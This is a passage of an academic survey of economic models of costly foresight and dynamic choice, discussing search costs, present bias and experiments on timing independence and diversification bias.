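Diasakos infers γ, which is not directly observed, by comparing people's choices with those of a fully rational agent who has the same preferences.

Suppose someone facing the first tree takes Upper and gets 5. She gives up 11.25 − 5 = 6.25, or 25/4, which Diasakos takes as the implied cost of extending her foresight from depth 1 to depth 4. Strictly, the forgone benefit is only a lower bound on that cost, as in his formal results, because a higher cost would explain her choice just as well.

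A second agent takes Middle and plans to go Up, but might not take the 20 if she reaches the last choice. Even if she plans to take the 5 there, her plan is worth 7.5, so she gives up at most 11.25 − 7.5 = 3.75. A thinking cost of that size is enough to explain why she did not look from depth 2 to depth 4. She did look as far as depth 2, so that step must have cost her less than it would cost the first agent, and perhaps nothing.

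An experimenter can narrow these bounds by changing the payoffs. Suppose the experimenter raises the reward of 8 in the smaller game by one unit at a time. If the agent still plans to take the 5 when the reward is 10, but plans to wait when it reaches 11, then the ratio γ(1)/γ(2) must lie between 10/5 = 2 and 11/5 = 2.2. Diasakos suggests doing this either with one person over many rounds or with many people who each see different payoffs.

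The same procedure could refute the model, which implies that raising the benefit of a deeper search, with everything else unchanged, never makes an agent search less deeply. If the agent plans to wait when the reward is 11 but goes back to taking the 5 when the reward is 12, no fixed γ can explain both choices. In the larger tree, a switch from Middle to Upper as the gain from the second step grows would contradict the model in the same way.

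The test works only for problems in which choices depend on how far the agent looked, as Diasakos specified in the 2008 version. If depths 1 and 4 lead to the same choice, the choice provides no information about cost. Someone who sees the same tree twenty times also gets to know it, so later rounds may require less thought. Part of the procedure relies on people's stated plans for a later choice, which may not be their real ones.

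### A fixed cost for every step

Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, specify the cost of thinking directly instead of inferring it from the quality of the choice. Looking h steps further costs h × q, where q is the constant cost of each step. In an earlier paper, *A Boundedly Rational Decision Algorithm*, they argued that when thinking is costly, people simplify a decision tree before they evaluate it.

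They tested the later model on undergraduates, using twelve randomly generated trees, each with ten rows of boxes and either five or ten columns. Each box held a number of points and led by chance to boxes in the next column. In each tree, the student picked a starting box in the first column and received the expected total points from there.

One starting box holds 5 and leads to a 4 with probability 0.65 or a −5 with probability 0.35. An agent who looks only at these next two boxes and counts everything beyond them as 0, its average value, values the start at 5 + 2.6 − 1.75 = 5.85. Following the likelier branch one column further changes her estimate to 5.82, and following the likeliest branch for another column raises it to 6.50. The true value, averaged over all 7,776 possible paths, is 4.12, so in this case two more steps of thinking make her estimate less accurate.

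The agent in this model wants to think only if it might change her choice. In the simplest version, suppose one option's estimated value is 1 higher than another's, and a closer look would move the higher estimate up or down by 3 with equal probability. Half the time the estimate falls to 2 below the other option's, and she gains 2 by switching. The look is worth ½ × 2 = 1. If it takes three steps and each lowers her payoff by 0.3, the total is 0.9 and she looks. At 0.4 per step, the total is 1.2 and she does not. If the lead were 4, the look could not change her choice and would be worth nothing. The tree experiments use a bell curve instead of two equally likely changes.

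In each round, the agent estimates the value of every available look, carries out the best one, and updates her estimates. Working out what to think about also takes a fixed amount of effort, F, each round. When the expected gain from the last look falls below F, she stops and picks a starting box, most likely the one that now looks best. She can consider a look of several steps at once, so a useless step need not keep her from reaching a useful one behind it.

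The agent judges each look as if it were her last, so she overlooks the chance that it will make another one worthwhile and tends to stop too soon. Gabaix and Laibson calculate how much too soon in a simple case with two options, where information arrives at a steady rate. The best policy is to stop when one option's lead reaches σ²/(4q), where σ² measures how much a unit of thinking time can change the estimate and q is the cost of that time. Their agent stops when the lead reaches about σ²/(10q).

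### Units and stakes

A fixed cost per step makes the agent's planning depth depend on the scale of her utility. In the first tree, suppose each step after the first costs 3. The net values are 5, 4.5, 1.5 and 2.25, so she stops at depth 1. Multiplying every utility by 10 leaves her preferences between gambles unchanged. But if the cost stays at 3, the net values become 50, 72, 69 and 103.5, and she plans to the end of the tree. Diasakos objects to the fixed cost for this reason.

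The objection is weaker when the cost of thinking is tied to the payoffs. Gabaix and Laibson suggest measuring this cost, q, as the time a step takes multiplied by the monetary value of that time. If the payoffs are also in money, an analyst who converts them from pounds to pence must also convert q.

The proportional cost avoids this problem, since multiplying every utility by 10 leaves the ratios V(t + 1)/V(t) unchanged. But adding the same amount to every utility changes the ratios, even though it also leaves preferences between gambles unchanged. Adding 100 to every payoff, for example, changes the low-cost agent's net values to 105, 86, 86 and 66.75, so she stops at depth 1 instead of looking to depth 4. Diasakos's model therefore depends on where the utility scale has its zero, and he gives no rule for placing it.

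The two kinds of cost also lead to different predictions about stakes. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount, and an experimenter multiplies every payoff by 1,000. She should think further ahead if each step has a fixed cost, but exactly as far as before if the cost is proportional and γ is unchanged. The second prediction seems implausible when the payoffs rise from a few pounds to thousands.

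Another disagreement is over whether averaging over chance takes effort. In the version of the model that Diasakos applies to experiments on lotteries and snacks, the agent knows the odds and can average over them effortlessly. Only her own later decisions make a problem hard to think through. The trees that Gabaix and Laibson gave their students contain no later decisions, so on this view a student could average over thousands of paths without effort. But Gabaix and Laibson found that their model explained the students' choices better than a model of perfect, effortless calculation, which suggests that averaging over chance takes effort too.

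*Costly Information Acquisition* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2006) reports two further experiments. Looking up information cost money in one and used up limited time in the other. The model predicted the overall pattern of what people looked up.

Diasakos argues that outperforming perfect rationality is too easy a test for a theory, because many other theories could pass it. He would rather see whether people search further when the benefit of searching rises. In the tree experiment, students made only one choice in each tree, so they never had a chance to abandon a plan partway through. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much people think ahead, and any link to dynamic inconsistency still depends on theory.

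### Deciding how long to decide

The agent needs to know V(t + 1) to decide whether the next step is worth taking, but she learns V(t + 1) only by taking it. In the smaller game, she looks further if the hidden reward is 12 but not if it is 8, and she can't tell which it is before looking. She might first roughly estimate whether looking is worthwhile, but that also takes thought, so she would have to decide whether to make the estimate. The economist John Conlisk raised this infinite regress as a problem for models of costly thinking in general.

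Diasakos has two replies. First, people do eventually choose, so their chain of deliberation must end after finitely many stages. He cites a model by Truman Bewley in which it is optimal for the chain to end. Second, his model describes only choices. People choose *as if* they had weighed the benefit of each depth against its cost, and he doesn't need to explain what actually goes on in their heads.

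The first reply shows that deliberation stops, but not that it stops at the best depth. Someone may stop because she is tired, or because she always looks two steps ahead. The second reply is reasonable for summarising choices that people have already made, but less helpful for predicting reversals. An agent who sensed an unseen reward of 12 would look for it and keep her plan, while one who did not would plan to take the 5 and later change her mind. To predict which will happen, we need to know what the agent can tell about a step before she takes it.

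Gabaix and Laibson come closer to an answer. Their agent needs only a sense of how much a look might change her estimate, which she could get from experience with similar problems. Each round of deciding what to think about reduces her payoff by F, and she uses the gain from the previous look to decide whether to start another round. Gabaix and Laibson claim that the model has no infinite regress, but it would be fairer to say that they stop the regress at a plausible point, because deciding whether to start another round does not reduce her payoff. They concede that working out the best look is a complex calculation, and treat it as a stand-in for intuition.

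### How much the model leaves open

The agent's belief about what she can't see, m, and her cost function, γ, can both vary freely, so the model can fit nearly any choice. In the first tree, Upper is consistent with a depth of 1 and Middle with every depth. Only Lower is ruled out, because even at depth 1 the agent can see that it yields 1 and Upper yields 5. Diasakos intends to exclude only choices that are clearly worse than another option at every depth.

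The cost function can also be chosen to give a desired result. To show that a unique best depth is possible, he offers γ(t) = exp(−k(t − t*)²), where t* is the depth the agent is supposed to choose. If k is large enough, t* is always the best depth, but the formula assumes t* from the start. It also shows that fixed-depth models such as Jehiel's are special cases of his, since penalizing every other depth heavily enough has the same effect as fixing the depth.

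Diasakos considers a fixed depth harder to refute than a chosen one. When a fixed-depth model makes a wrong prediction, its defender can always say that the true depth was different. His own model can be defended in a similar way, by adjusting γ or m. It requires that a greater benefit not shorten the search, which limits this defence, but only if γ and m stay fixed while the payoffs change.

The economist Bentley MacLeod argued that separating the agent's belief from the search cost makes problems look easier than they are, because forming expectations about an uncertain future also takes effort. He preferred to combine the two in a single rule of thumb for how promising a line of search looks. Diasakos accepts that his agent forms her expectations without effort. This assumption lets him attribute every departure from rational choice to the cost of search, and so estimate that cost from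 behaviour.

The estimate would be more informative if it carried over to new problems. Diasakos proposes measuring people's search costs in one problem and using them to predict choices in others of similar complexity. That would remove most of the freedom in choosing γ, provided there were an independent way to judge which problems are similarly complex. In his own applications, he shows only that for each of several puzzling experimental results, some search cost would produce it.

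## Why choosing in advance and choosing on the spot can differ

People sometimes choose one option when they must commit before a draw and another when they can wait for its result. Diasakos uses his model to explain this with a pair of problems from the 1998 experiment by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden. They have the same structure as the £14 game:

- First draw
  - 75%: the game ends with £0
  - 25%: play continues
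    - Safe: £10 for certain
    - Draw: a second draw
      - 80%: £16
      - 20%: £0

In the on-the-spot version, the player chooses between Safe and Draw after winning the first draw. In the advance version, she commits to one of them before that draw. Either way, Safe gives her a 25% chance of £10 and Draw gives her a 20% chance of £16. If she maximises expected utility and thinking takes her no time or effort, she makes the same choice in both versions.

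### Thinking about a choice that may never arise

Let p be the probability that play continues, q the probability of winning the second draw, and u the player's utility. Before the first draw, Safe is better than Draw by

δ = p · [u(10) − q · u(16) − (1 − q) · u(0)].

The bracket is multiplied by p because her choice matters only if she wins the first draw. Once she has won it, the advantage of Safe is the whole bracket, δ/p.

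Suppose that δ is positive and that comparing the two options costs her c in utility. On the spot, the comparison is worth making if c is at most δ/p. In advance, it isn't worth making if c is greater than δ. So her choices can differ when

δ < c ≤ δ/p.

Diasakos lets the two versions have different costs. The advance cost must then be above δ and the on-the-spot cost at most δ/p.

For example, let u(x) = ln(1 + x), with x in pounds. Then u(10) is 2.398 and 0.8 × u(16) is 2.267, so δ/p is 0.131 and δ is 0.033. A player with a search cost of 0.1 thinks the choice through on the spot and takes the £10, but she doesn't think it through in advance.

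In money terms, this player on the spot values the second draw as much as £8.65 for certain, so choosing it over £10 by mistake is like losing £1.35. Before the first draw, she values a 25% chance of £10 at 82p and a 20% chance of £16 at 76p, so choosing the wrong one is like losing 6p. People plausibly wouldn't think hard to save 6p.

The width of this range depends on p. The highest cost that produces the difference is four times the lowest when p is 0.25, but only about 1.1 times when p is 0.9. The model therefore predicts the biggest discrepancies for plans about unlikely events.

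The example also works only if the player dislikes risk quite strongly, because the second draw pays £12.80 on average. If her utility were the square root of the amount, Draw would be slightly better (3.20 against 3.16), and she would gamble in both versions if she thought about it.

A further difficulty is that Diasakos usually makes the search cost a share of the plan's value. Before the first draw, the value of the best plan is also only a quarter of what it is afterwards, since u(0) is 0 here. If thinking used up the same share of the value in both versions, the cost would shrink exactly as much as the benefit and her choices would match. Her choices differ only if thinking uses up more than 5.5% of the value in advance and at most 5.5% on the spot. A fixed cost per step, like Gabaix and Laibson's, produces the difference without this adjustment.

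### Indifference and the 57%

In their 1998 experiment, Cubitt and colleagues paid people real money and designed the test so that it did not assume any of the principles it tested. Diasakos reports that up to 70% of the players took the £10 on the spot, but 57% chose the second draw when they had to commit in advance. The difference was statistically significant.

The inequality explains why a player might stop choosing Safe, but not why she would prefer Draw. In the model, a player is indifferent between the two if comparing them takes too much effort. If every player were indifferent in advance and picked at random, about half would choose Draw. A result of 57% is within sampling error of half unless the group had at least about 200 people, so the figure alone doesn't refute the model.

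It is harder to reconcile with the choices made on the spot. About 30% of players chose Draw there, which suggests that some people prefer it after thinking. Suppose those people also think in advance and choose Draw again. If about three-quarters of the other 70% don't think in advance and pick at random, half of them choose Draw, and its total share is 30% + 27% = 57%. This matches the data, but only if the people who like the gamble think ahead and most of the cautious ones don't. If both groups were equally likely to skip the thinking, Draw's share could not exceed 50%.

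Diasakos points out that his explanation also applies to dynamic consistency if the early choice is a plan that the player can revise. She is then indifferent between the plans at the start but strictly prefers Safe when she has to act. This is weaker than the reversal in the 5-or-8 game, where the agent had a preferred plan. The lotteries are therefore a better example of how search costs break timing independence than of how they overturn a plan.

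### Two explanations without search costs

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proposed a theory in which the player has common-ratio preferences and treats her later self as a separate decision maker. As in the £14 game, she chooses the gamble when she commits in advance but the certain sum when she decides on the spot, however deeply she thinks.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden also gave people a third problem, a direct choice between a simple lottery for the £10 and a two-stage lottery for the £16. Choices in this problem did not differ significantly from those in the advance version. That counts against the isolation effect, a proposal by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people ignore whatever the options have in common, which here is the first draw. Someone who did this would make the same choice in advance as on the spot. Of the theories that Cubitt, Starmer and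 Sugden considered, which included Machina's, only Karni and Safra's allowed those two choices to differ. The search-cost model also predicts the same choice in the third problem and the advance version, so this comparison doesn't separate it from Karni and Safra's theory.

Diasakos considers another explanation, based on work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Before the first draw, the player has won nothing, so neither option involves a loss. Afterwards, she may already regard the £10 as hers. Draw then gives her an 80% chance of gaining £6 and a 20% chance of losing £10.

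As a simple version, suppose she values gains at their amount but counts each pound lost as L pounds. On the spot, Draw is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 × L = 4.8 − 2L. If L is above 2.4, this is negative and she keeps the £10. In advance, Draw is worth 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 and Safe is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so she commits to Draw. Like Karni and Safra's theory, this predicts that in advance she prefers Draw rather than being indifferent, which makes it easier to explain why a majority choose it.

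The explanations also differ on which version a player would rather be offered:

| Explanation | Choice in advance | Choice on the spot | Version she values more beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost | indifferent | Safe | depends on the costs |
| Common-ratio preferences | Draw | Safe | advance |
| Reference point | Draw | Safe | neither |

A player with common-ratio preferences values the advance version more because it lets her commit to the 20% chance of £16, whereas she knows she will take the £10 if she waits. On the reference-point account, she has no reason to pay more for one game than the other, because she values both from the same starting point, before either begins.

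Another way to tell the explanations apart would be to change the size of the prizes. If both prizes were 100 times larger, the player with logarithmic utility would have a δ of about 0.25. With a search cost of 0.1, she would then think in advance as well, choose Safe in both versions, and satisfy timing independence. In the simple reference-point calculation, multiplying the prizes changes nothing, so she would still choose Draw in advance and Safe on the spot. The published percentages come from prizes of one size, so they cannot be used for this test.

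### What people would pay to play

Hey and Paradiso measured how much people valued each version. Forty students at the University of York bid for nine games. For each game, a counter on their screens rose from zero, and each student pressed a key when it reached the most she would pay. The experimenters then picked one game at random, and the highest bidder for that game paid the second-highest bid and played the game for real. The winner's bid does not set the price she pays, so a student has no reason to bid more or less than the game is worth to her.

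The nine games form three sets. Each set presents the same two prospects in three ways. The sequential game is the on-the-spot version and the planned game is the advance version. In the non-sequential game, the student simply picks one of two lotteries at the start. These were the average bids:

| Prospects on offer | Sequential | Planned | Non-sequential | Higher average payout of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
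| 30% chance of £4, or 24% of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 | £2.88 |
| 60% chance of £4, or 48% of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 | £3.36 |
| 30% chance of £4, or 6% of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 | £2.40 |

In all three sets, students bid significantly less for the planned game than for either of the others. Their bids for the sequential and non-sequential games did not differ significantly.

Common-ratio preferences predict the opposite, and the reference-point account predicts no difference. Search costs explain at least the direction of the difference. A player who commits in advance must think before she knows whether her choice will matter, while one who waits thinks only if play continues. Waiting therefore saves her (1 − p) × c on average, where p is the probability that play continues and c is the search cost.

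However, the gap seems too large for saved effort alone to explain. In the first set, where p is 0.3, students bid £2.09 more for the sequential game than for the planned one. If saved effort explained all of this, they would have to value avoiding the comparison at about £3, which is more than the game pays on average. The non-sequential game also makes students choose before any draw, yet they bid almost as much for it as for the sequential game. So something about the planned presentation other than the effort of thinking early probably put them off. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may like to postpone decisions. Neither suggestion explains why the same students bid so much for the non-sequential game, where they also had to choose early.

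The bids are also hard to take at face value. Students offered an average of £7.77 for a game with an average payoff of at most £2.40. The statistical tests use 20 bids per game, although 40 students took part, and Hey and Paradiso do not explain the difference when they present the results.

Diasakos describes a Hey and Paradiso experiment, with prizes of 50 and 30, that suggests the opposite preference. In it, 56% of subjects valued the advance and on-the-spot versions equally, and a third would pay significantly more for the advance version. He explains this by assuming that thinking takes trivial effort for the majority and, for the others, less effort in advance than on the spot. To explain the York bids in the table, he would need the opposite assumption. Because the model can fit either result by changing which version takes more effort, neither result gives it much support.

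Hey and Paradiso point out that someone may like one version better and still choose the same option in both, or like both versions equally and choose differently. Their experiment measured which version people valued more, while the 1998 experiment measured which option people chose.

### An investment that did not depend on timing

Hopfensitz and van Winden (2007), in *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, found support for timing independence. They gave each of 192 students in Amsterdam €15 to divide between a safe project, which returned the money, and a risky one, which had equal chances of returning 2.5 times the investment or nothing. Some students also faced a one-in-three risk of losing everything, however they had invested. Depending on their group, these students learned the outcome of this risk before they invested, after they invested but before the project's result, or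 after that result.

The extra risk changed how much the students invested, contrary to the isolation effect, but its timing made little difference. The timing did clearly affect how the students felt, and Hopfensitz and van Winden suggest that these emotions could explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

Their result is weaker evidence against the search-cost model than it first appears. The chance of surviving the extra risk was two in three, so thinking before it was worth two-thirds as much as thinking after it. Only students whose search costs fell in the narrow range between those two values would have chosen differently. In the 1998 lotteries, thinking in advance was worth only a quarter as much as thinking afterwards. The students were also investing €15 that they already had in an envelope, which may have been enough to make them think carefully in every group. A fairer test of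 the model would keep the investment task and make survival much less likely.

### Whether the first draw leaves a trace

A player's choice after the first draw might depend on having just won, as well as on when the choice is made. The search-cost model rules out an effect of winning because its agent respects separability.

Other theories predict an effect, but in different directions. On Machina's view, a player with common-ratio preferences still takes the closed branch into account and gambles more often after a first draw than she would without one. Psychological research on mood suggests the reverse. People in a good mood tend to avoid serious risks, so someone who has just been lucky may gamble less often.

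Game shows seem like a natural place to look. Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* appear to take different risks depending on how lucky they have been. But Cubitt and colleagues point out that the data contain no contestants who faced essentially the same choice after different histories. They controlled this in their own experiment at Nottingham, published in 2010, which used the £14 game. Everyone who reached the choice had the same two options, but people got there in different ways:

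| History | Took part | Reached the choice | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 27 (56%) |
| Picked one of eight squares, six of which lost | 162 | 50 | 24 (48%) |
| Picked six of eight squares, one of which lost | 167 | 46 | 24 (52%) |

Both sets of squares gave a 25% chance of survival. The experimenters expected six lucky picks to lift people's mood more than one would. Each person faced only one task for real money, because a series of tasks would form a larger decision tree. Interpreting the choices would then require assumptions about the principles the experiment was testing.

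The differences in the table are well within chance (χ² = 0.67), but with about 50 choices in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. When the two groups with a history are pooled, their gambling rate is 6 percentage points below that of the group without one (95% confidence interval from about 24 points below to 11 points above).

That is enough to exclude a large effect of the kind Machina predicted. In a questionnaire afterwards, 54% of the subjects preferred a 75% chance of £30 to a certain £18. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by five, 88% preferred the gamble. So these people had common-ratio preferences, at least in hypothetical choices. If they had weighed the closed branch as Machina suggested, winners should have gambled far more often. When asked for their reasons, only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned the past.

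This also limits the reference-point explanation. A player whose reference point moved only partly after the first draw would gamble more than someone with no history, and there was no sign of that. The explanation is still possible if her reference point adjusts completely once she can have the sure sum.

Cubitt and colleagues add that three earlier experiments each found more evidence against other principles of dynamic choice than against separability. In one of them, reported in *Dynamic decision-making under uncertainty*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) used accumulator gambles to recreate the hope, fear and disappointment of real risk-taking.

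Separability may hold less reliably when the missed branch was valuable. In the Nottingham experiment, everyone who lost at the squares got nothing from the task. Ruiz Martos (2017), in *Individual Dynamic Choice Behaviour and the Common Consequence Effect*, varied what people would have received on the branch they did not reach. Her subjects violated both separability and dynamic consistency, and the violations were related to the value of the missed outcome. The search-cost model cannot explain this, because the player has nothing to search on a branch she can no longer reach.

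### The same person in several problems

Comparing groups shows that timing affects choices on average, but not which principle a particular person violates. In *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), Nebout and Dubois therefore gave each subject several versions of the problem to test dynamic consistency, separability (which they call consequentialism) and the reduction of compound lotteries. Reduction means treating a two-stage lottery as a single lottery with the same overall chances, so a 25% chance of reaching a lottery with an 80% chance of winning counts as a 20% chance of winning.

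More than a quarter of their subjects violated two of the dynamic principles but showed neither the common ratio effect nor any other violation of expected utility in simple lotteries. Karni and Safra's explanation cannot account for these people's choices, since it starts from the common ratio effect. Search costs could, because they can lead people to choose differently in different versions of a problem even if their underlying preferences fit expected utility.

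But ordinary mistakes could also produce this pattern. The three principles link four choices in a chain: one between simple lotteries with low chances, one made in advance between two-stage lotteries, one made after the first draw, and one between the remaining options on their own. If someone carelessly chooses Draw in one of the two middle choices and Safe in the other three, that one mistake violates two principles, because it differs from the choices before and after it. Nebout and Dubois also found that violations varied with the size of the probabilities and prizes. Carelessness alone would not obviously cause this, but the finding doesn't show that the effort of thinking did either.

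People who depart from expected utility are not necessarily dynamically inconsistent. In *Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?*, Nebout and Willinger sorted such people into naive, sophisticated and resolute types, and found that most were still dynamically consistent in Strotz's sense of choosing a plan they would actually carry out.

Results are similar in experiments where people do not know the odds. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked people to choose bets on an urn of coloured balls before and after receiving a signal. Most people who did not mind the unknown odds satisfied both dynamic consistency and separability. Most of those who disliked them violated at least one, and they were more likely to satisfy separability than dynamic consistency. Caferra, Hey and colleagues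 (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, had people divide a sum of money twice, with a random event of unknown probability after each decision, and found that a significant proportion showed no dynamic inconsistency.

### Choosing several things at once

Search costs may also matter when people choose between two things to consume at different times. People often choose more variety when they make several choices together than when they make them one at a time, a pattern psychologists call diversification bias. Diasakos applies his model to two experiments on this bias.

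In one study, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson let students choose from six snacks, to eat one at each of three weekly class meetings. When they chose all three at the first meeting, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with only 9% when they chose one each week.

Daniel Read and George Loewenstein ran the other experiment on Halloween, with trick-or-treaters who came to two adjacent houses. Some children chose one chocolate bar at each house, while others chose two at the first house, from piles large enough that taking two of the same kind would not seem rude. Every child who chose both bars together took one of each kind, compared with 48% of those who chose one at each house.

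In Diasakos's model of the Halloween choice, there are two kinds of bar, and all that matters is whether the two bars she picks match. The chooser doesn't yet know whether she will want a change. Suppose a varied pair is always worth 6 to her. A matching pair is worth 10 if she still wants the same thing the second time, which has a 52% chance, and 4 if she has grown tired of it. On average, the matching pair is worth 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 4 = 7.12, so she should choose it if she has to pick both bars at once.

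To discover this, she must think about the second bar as well as the first. She won't do so if the extra step costs more than 7.12 − 6 = 1.12. In general, Diasakos's condition for failing to look ahead is

cost of the second step > average value of a matching pair − average value of a varied pair.

Choosing both bars together commits her to a plan she made carelessly. If she chooses one at a time, she may make the same bad plan to take a different bar at the second house, but she can change it when she gets there. By then she knows what she wants and can decide easily, so she takes a different bar only when she has grown tired of the first, which happens 48% of the time.

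The condition explains why the agent might overlook the better pair, but not why she would choose variety. At a depth of one, Diasakos's agent assumes the worst about the second bar. The worst she can expect on average is a varied pair, worth 6, whichever bar she takes first. Diasakos concludes that she chooses the varied pair, but expecting a bad outcome is not a reason to choose it. She has not compared the possible second bars, so she should be indifferent, like the player who commits in advance to one of the lotteries. Diasakos acknowledges that his model does not explain why people err towards variety.

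If Simonson's students had picked at random from the six snacks, about 56% would have chosen three different ones. The actual figure was 64%, so students who hardly thought about later weeks could account for most of the result. The 9% who chose three different snacks when choosing on the day is much further from chance, and it fits people who mostly want their favourite each time. In the Halloween experiment, picking at random between two bars would have given a varied pair only half the time, but all of the children chose two different bars, so they must have had some positive reason for variety.

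Simonson suggested that people choosing several things at once follow a rule of thumb and pick different ones. Richard Thaler proposed instead that people wrongly predict what they will enjoy later. Either could explain which way the choices differ, which the search-cost model does not. Someone might use Simonson's rule because working out what she will want does not seem worth the effort. The effort of thinking would then explain when she uses the rule that determines her choices.

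Choosing variety in advance may not be an error. If a varied pair were worth 8 instead of 6, it would be better on average than the matching pair, which is worth 7.12. A child who could think without effort would then always choose variety in advance, because it protects her against growing tired of one bar. When choosing one bar at a time, she would take a different one only 48% of the time. These rates match both Halloween figures without any search costs. Diasakos excludes this case by assuming that variety is worse on average, since otherwise there would be no paradox to explain, but the experiment gives no independent evidence for that assumption.

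Researchers have also found diversification bias in retirement savings plans, supermarket purchases, lottery tickets and music. Some of these choices involve much more money than a chocolate bar, which could help distinguish between the explanations. If people choose variety because thinking ahead is too much trouble, they should do it less when a poor combination would cost them more. If they choose it to protect themselves against not knowing their future tastes, they have no reason to stop when the stakes are higher.

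## Telling short foresight from impatience

A woman who planned to wait for £100 but then took £60 may have wanted money sooner once she could have it, or she may have misjudged beforehand what each reward would be worth to her. Her choices fit both explanations. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures on a smaller scale. Economists have since quoted him in support of two models, one in which people forecast the future badly and one in which they foresee it but find it hard to care. Better information would help a bad forecaster, while an impatient person might need a savings account that she can't withdraw from early.

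### A patient agent who seems impatient

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a bad forecaster who is perfectly patient. A pleasure counts the same to her whenever it comes, but she can't picture distant pleasures accurately.

Let a reward be t days away and truly worth u to her. When she imagines it, she gets a signal s, which is u plus a random error. The errors average zero, and their variance is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. She also knows from experience that rewards of this kind are worth μ on average, with variance v. To combine the two, she uses Bayes' rule, which here weights each source by its precision (one divided by its variance). The weight on her signal is

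D(t) = (1/σ²t) / (1/σ²t + 1/v) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v,

and her estimate is μ + D(t) · (s − μ). The further away the reward, the less she trusts her own picture of it and the closer her estimate stays to μ.

If μ is 0, her average estimate is u/(1 + αt), the formula for hyperbolic discounting. With α = 1, her average estimates of £60 on day 10 and £100 on day 12 match the values in the earlier example of present bias, so she typically plans to wait for the £100 but then takes the £60. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a discount function to such choices would recover D(t) exactly. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the agent was impatient.

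The typical choice reverses if the later reward is actually larger but, when the earlier reward becomes immediate, the shrunken estimate of the later reward is smaller than the earlier one. Here the average estimate of the later reward is 100/3, or about £33.3, which is less than £60, so the typical choice reverses. If the later reward were £200, its average estimate on day 10 would be £66.7, and she would usually wait.

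Her errors are random, so not everyone like her reverses. If rewards of this kind have a standard deviation of £50, about 45% of people like her would choose the £60 on day 0, and about 87% would on day 10. Gabaix and Laibson write that all of them would choose the earlier reward by day 10, but their formula for choice probabilities implies that only a majority would.

The shape of D(t) depends on how the errors grow with delay. D(t) produces this kind of reversal whenever the variance of the errors grows in proportion to the delay or more slowly. If the variance grew exponentially in just the right way, D(t) would be exponential and the typical choice would never reverse, but Gabaix and Laibson consider that assumption unrealistically strong. If the errors were equally large for every future date and absent for the present, D(t) would be the same fraction for all future dates, which is the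 simplest form of present bias.

An agent's foresight can fade gradually or, with a search horizon, stop at a certain step. In both cases, she changes her mind because her estimate of the rewards has improved.

### Patience that takes effort

The person who finds it hard to care appears in Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, which extends an earlier model of theirs. She knows exactly what each future reward will be worth, but she has to make a mental effort to give it weight. If a reward at date t has utility u, she chooses a weight D between 0 and 1 to maximise

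D · u − φₜ(D),

where φₜ(D) is the effort of caring that much about date t. The effort rises ever more steeply with D, and at the margin it is at least as great for later dates. She raises D until a little more effort costs as much as it gains. If the marginal effort for some date is 100 × D, she gives a reward of 20 a weight of 0.2 and a reward of 80 a weight of 0.8. She is therefore more patient about larger rewards, a pattern that economists call the magnitude effect and have often found in experiments.

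The 2026 paper adds a limit to the total effort she can make. In one of its examples, she prefers $300 in two periods to $100 now. If both options also include $200 in one period, she may switch to the $100. Suppose that utility equals the dollar amount, effort rises with the square of the weight, and she can give a single future reward a weight of at most ½. With two future rewards, the squares of the weights can then add up to at most ¼.

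| Now | One period | Two periods | Weights on future rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $300 | 0.5 | 150 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | none | 100 |
| $0 | $200 | $300 | 0.28 and 0.42 | 180 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | 0.5 | 200 |

The $200 draws effort away from the $300, so the patient option loses its advantage. Noor and Takeoka call this a violation of separability, by which they mean separability between dates. This is unrelated to the branches of a decision tree that an agent can no longer reach.

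They also use the limit to explain why people may become more patient with age. An old person has fewer future years to spread the same effort over than a young person does. Jehiel and Lilico's smokers also choose more patiently as they get older, but they do so because they see further ahead.

### Impatience with the whole map in view

In the third model, the agent's foresight is perfect and effortless, so only present bias can upset her plans. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, draw a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. At every point, the agent considers all the routes to the goal and picks the one with the lowest value of

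cost of the next step + β × (total cost of all later steps),

where β is less than 1. This naive agent takes one step and then repeats the calculation.

In their opening example β is ½, and the second and third routes share their first step:

| Step costs | Judged at the start | Judged after the shared step |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 | no longer available |
| 8, 8, 8 | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
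| 8, 2, 16 | 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

She sets out on the second route, switches to the third, and pays 26 in all. The cheapest route costs 20.

The same rule makes her abandon projects. Suppose a project has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and then yields a reward worth 7 units. At the start she compares 1 plus half of 4, which is 3, with half of 7, which is 3.5, and begins. After the first step she compares 4 with 3.5 and gives up, so her first unit of effort is wasted. A patient agent who could see the last step and its reward would finish, because 7 is more than 4.

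Present bias also makes an agent procrastinate. The economist George Akerlof once put off posting a parcel day after day, always meaning to send it tomorrow. If sending it costs c, each day's delay costs x, and the agent weights future costs by β, she waits whenever x + βc is less than c. With β = ½, c = 10 and x = 1, she compares 6 with 10 every day and waits until the deadline.

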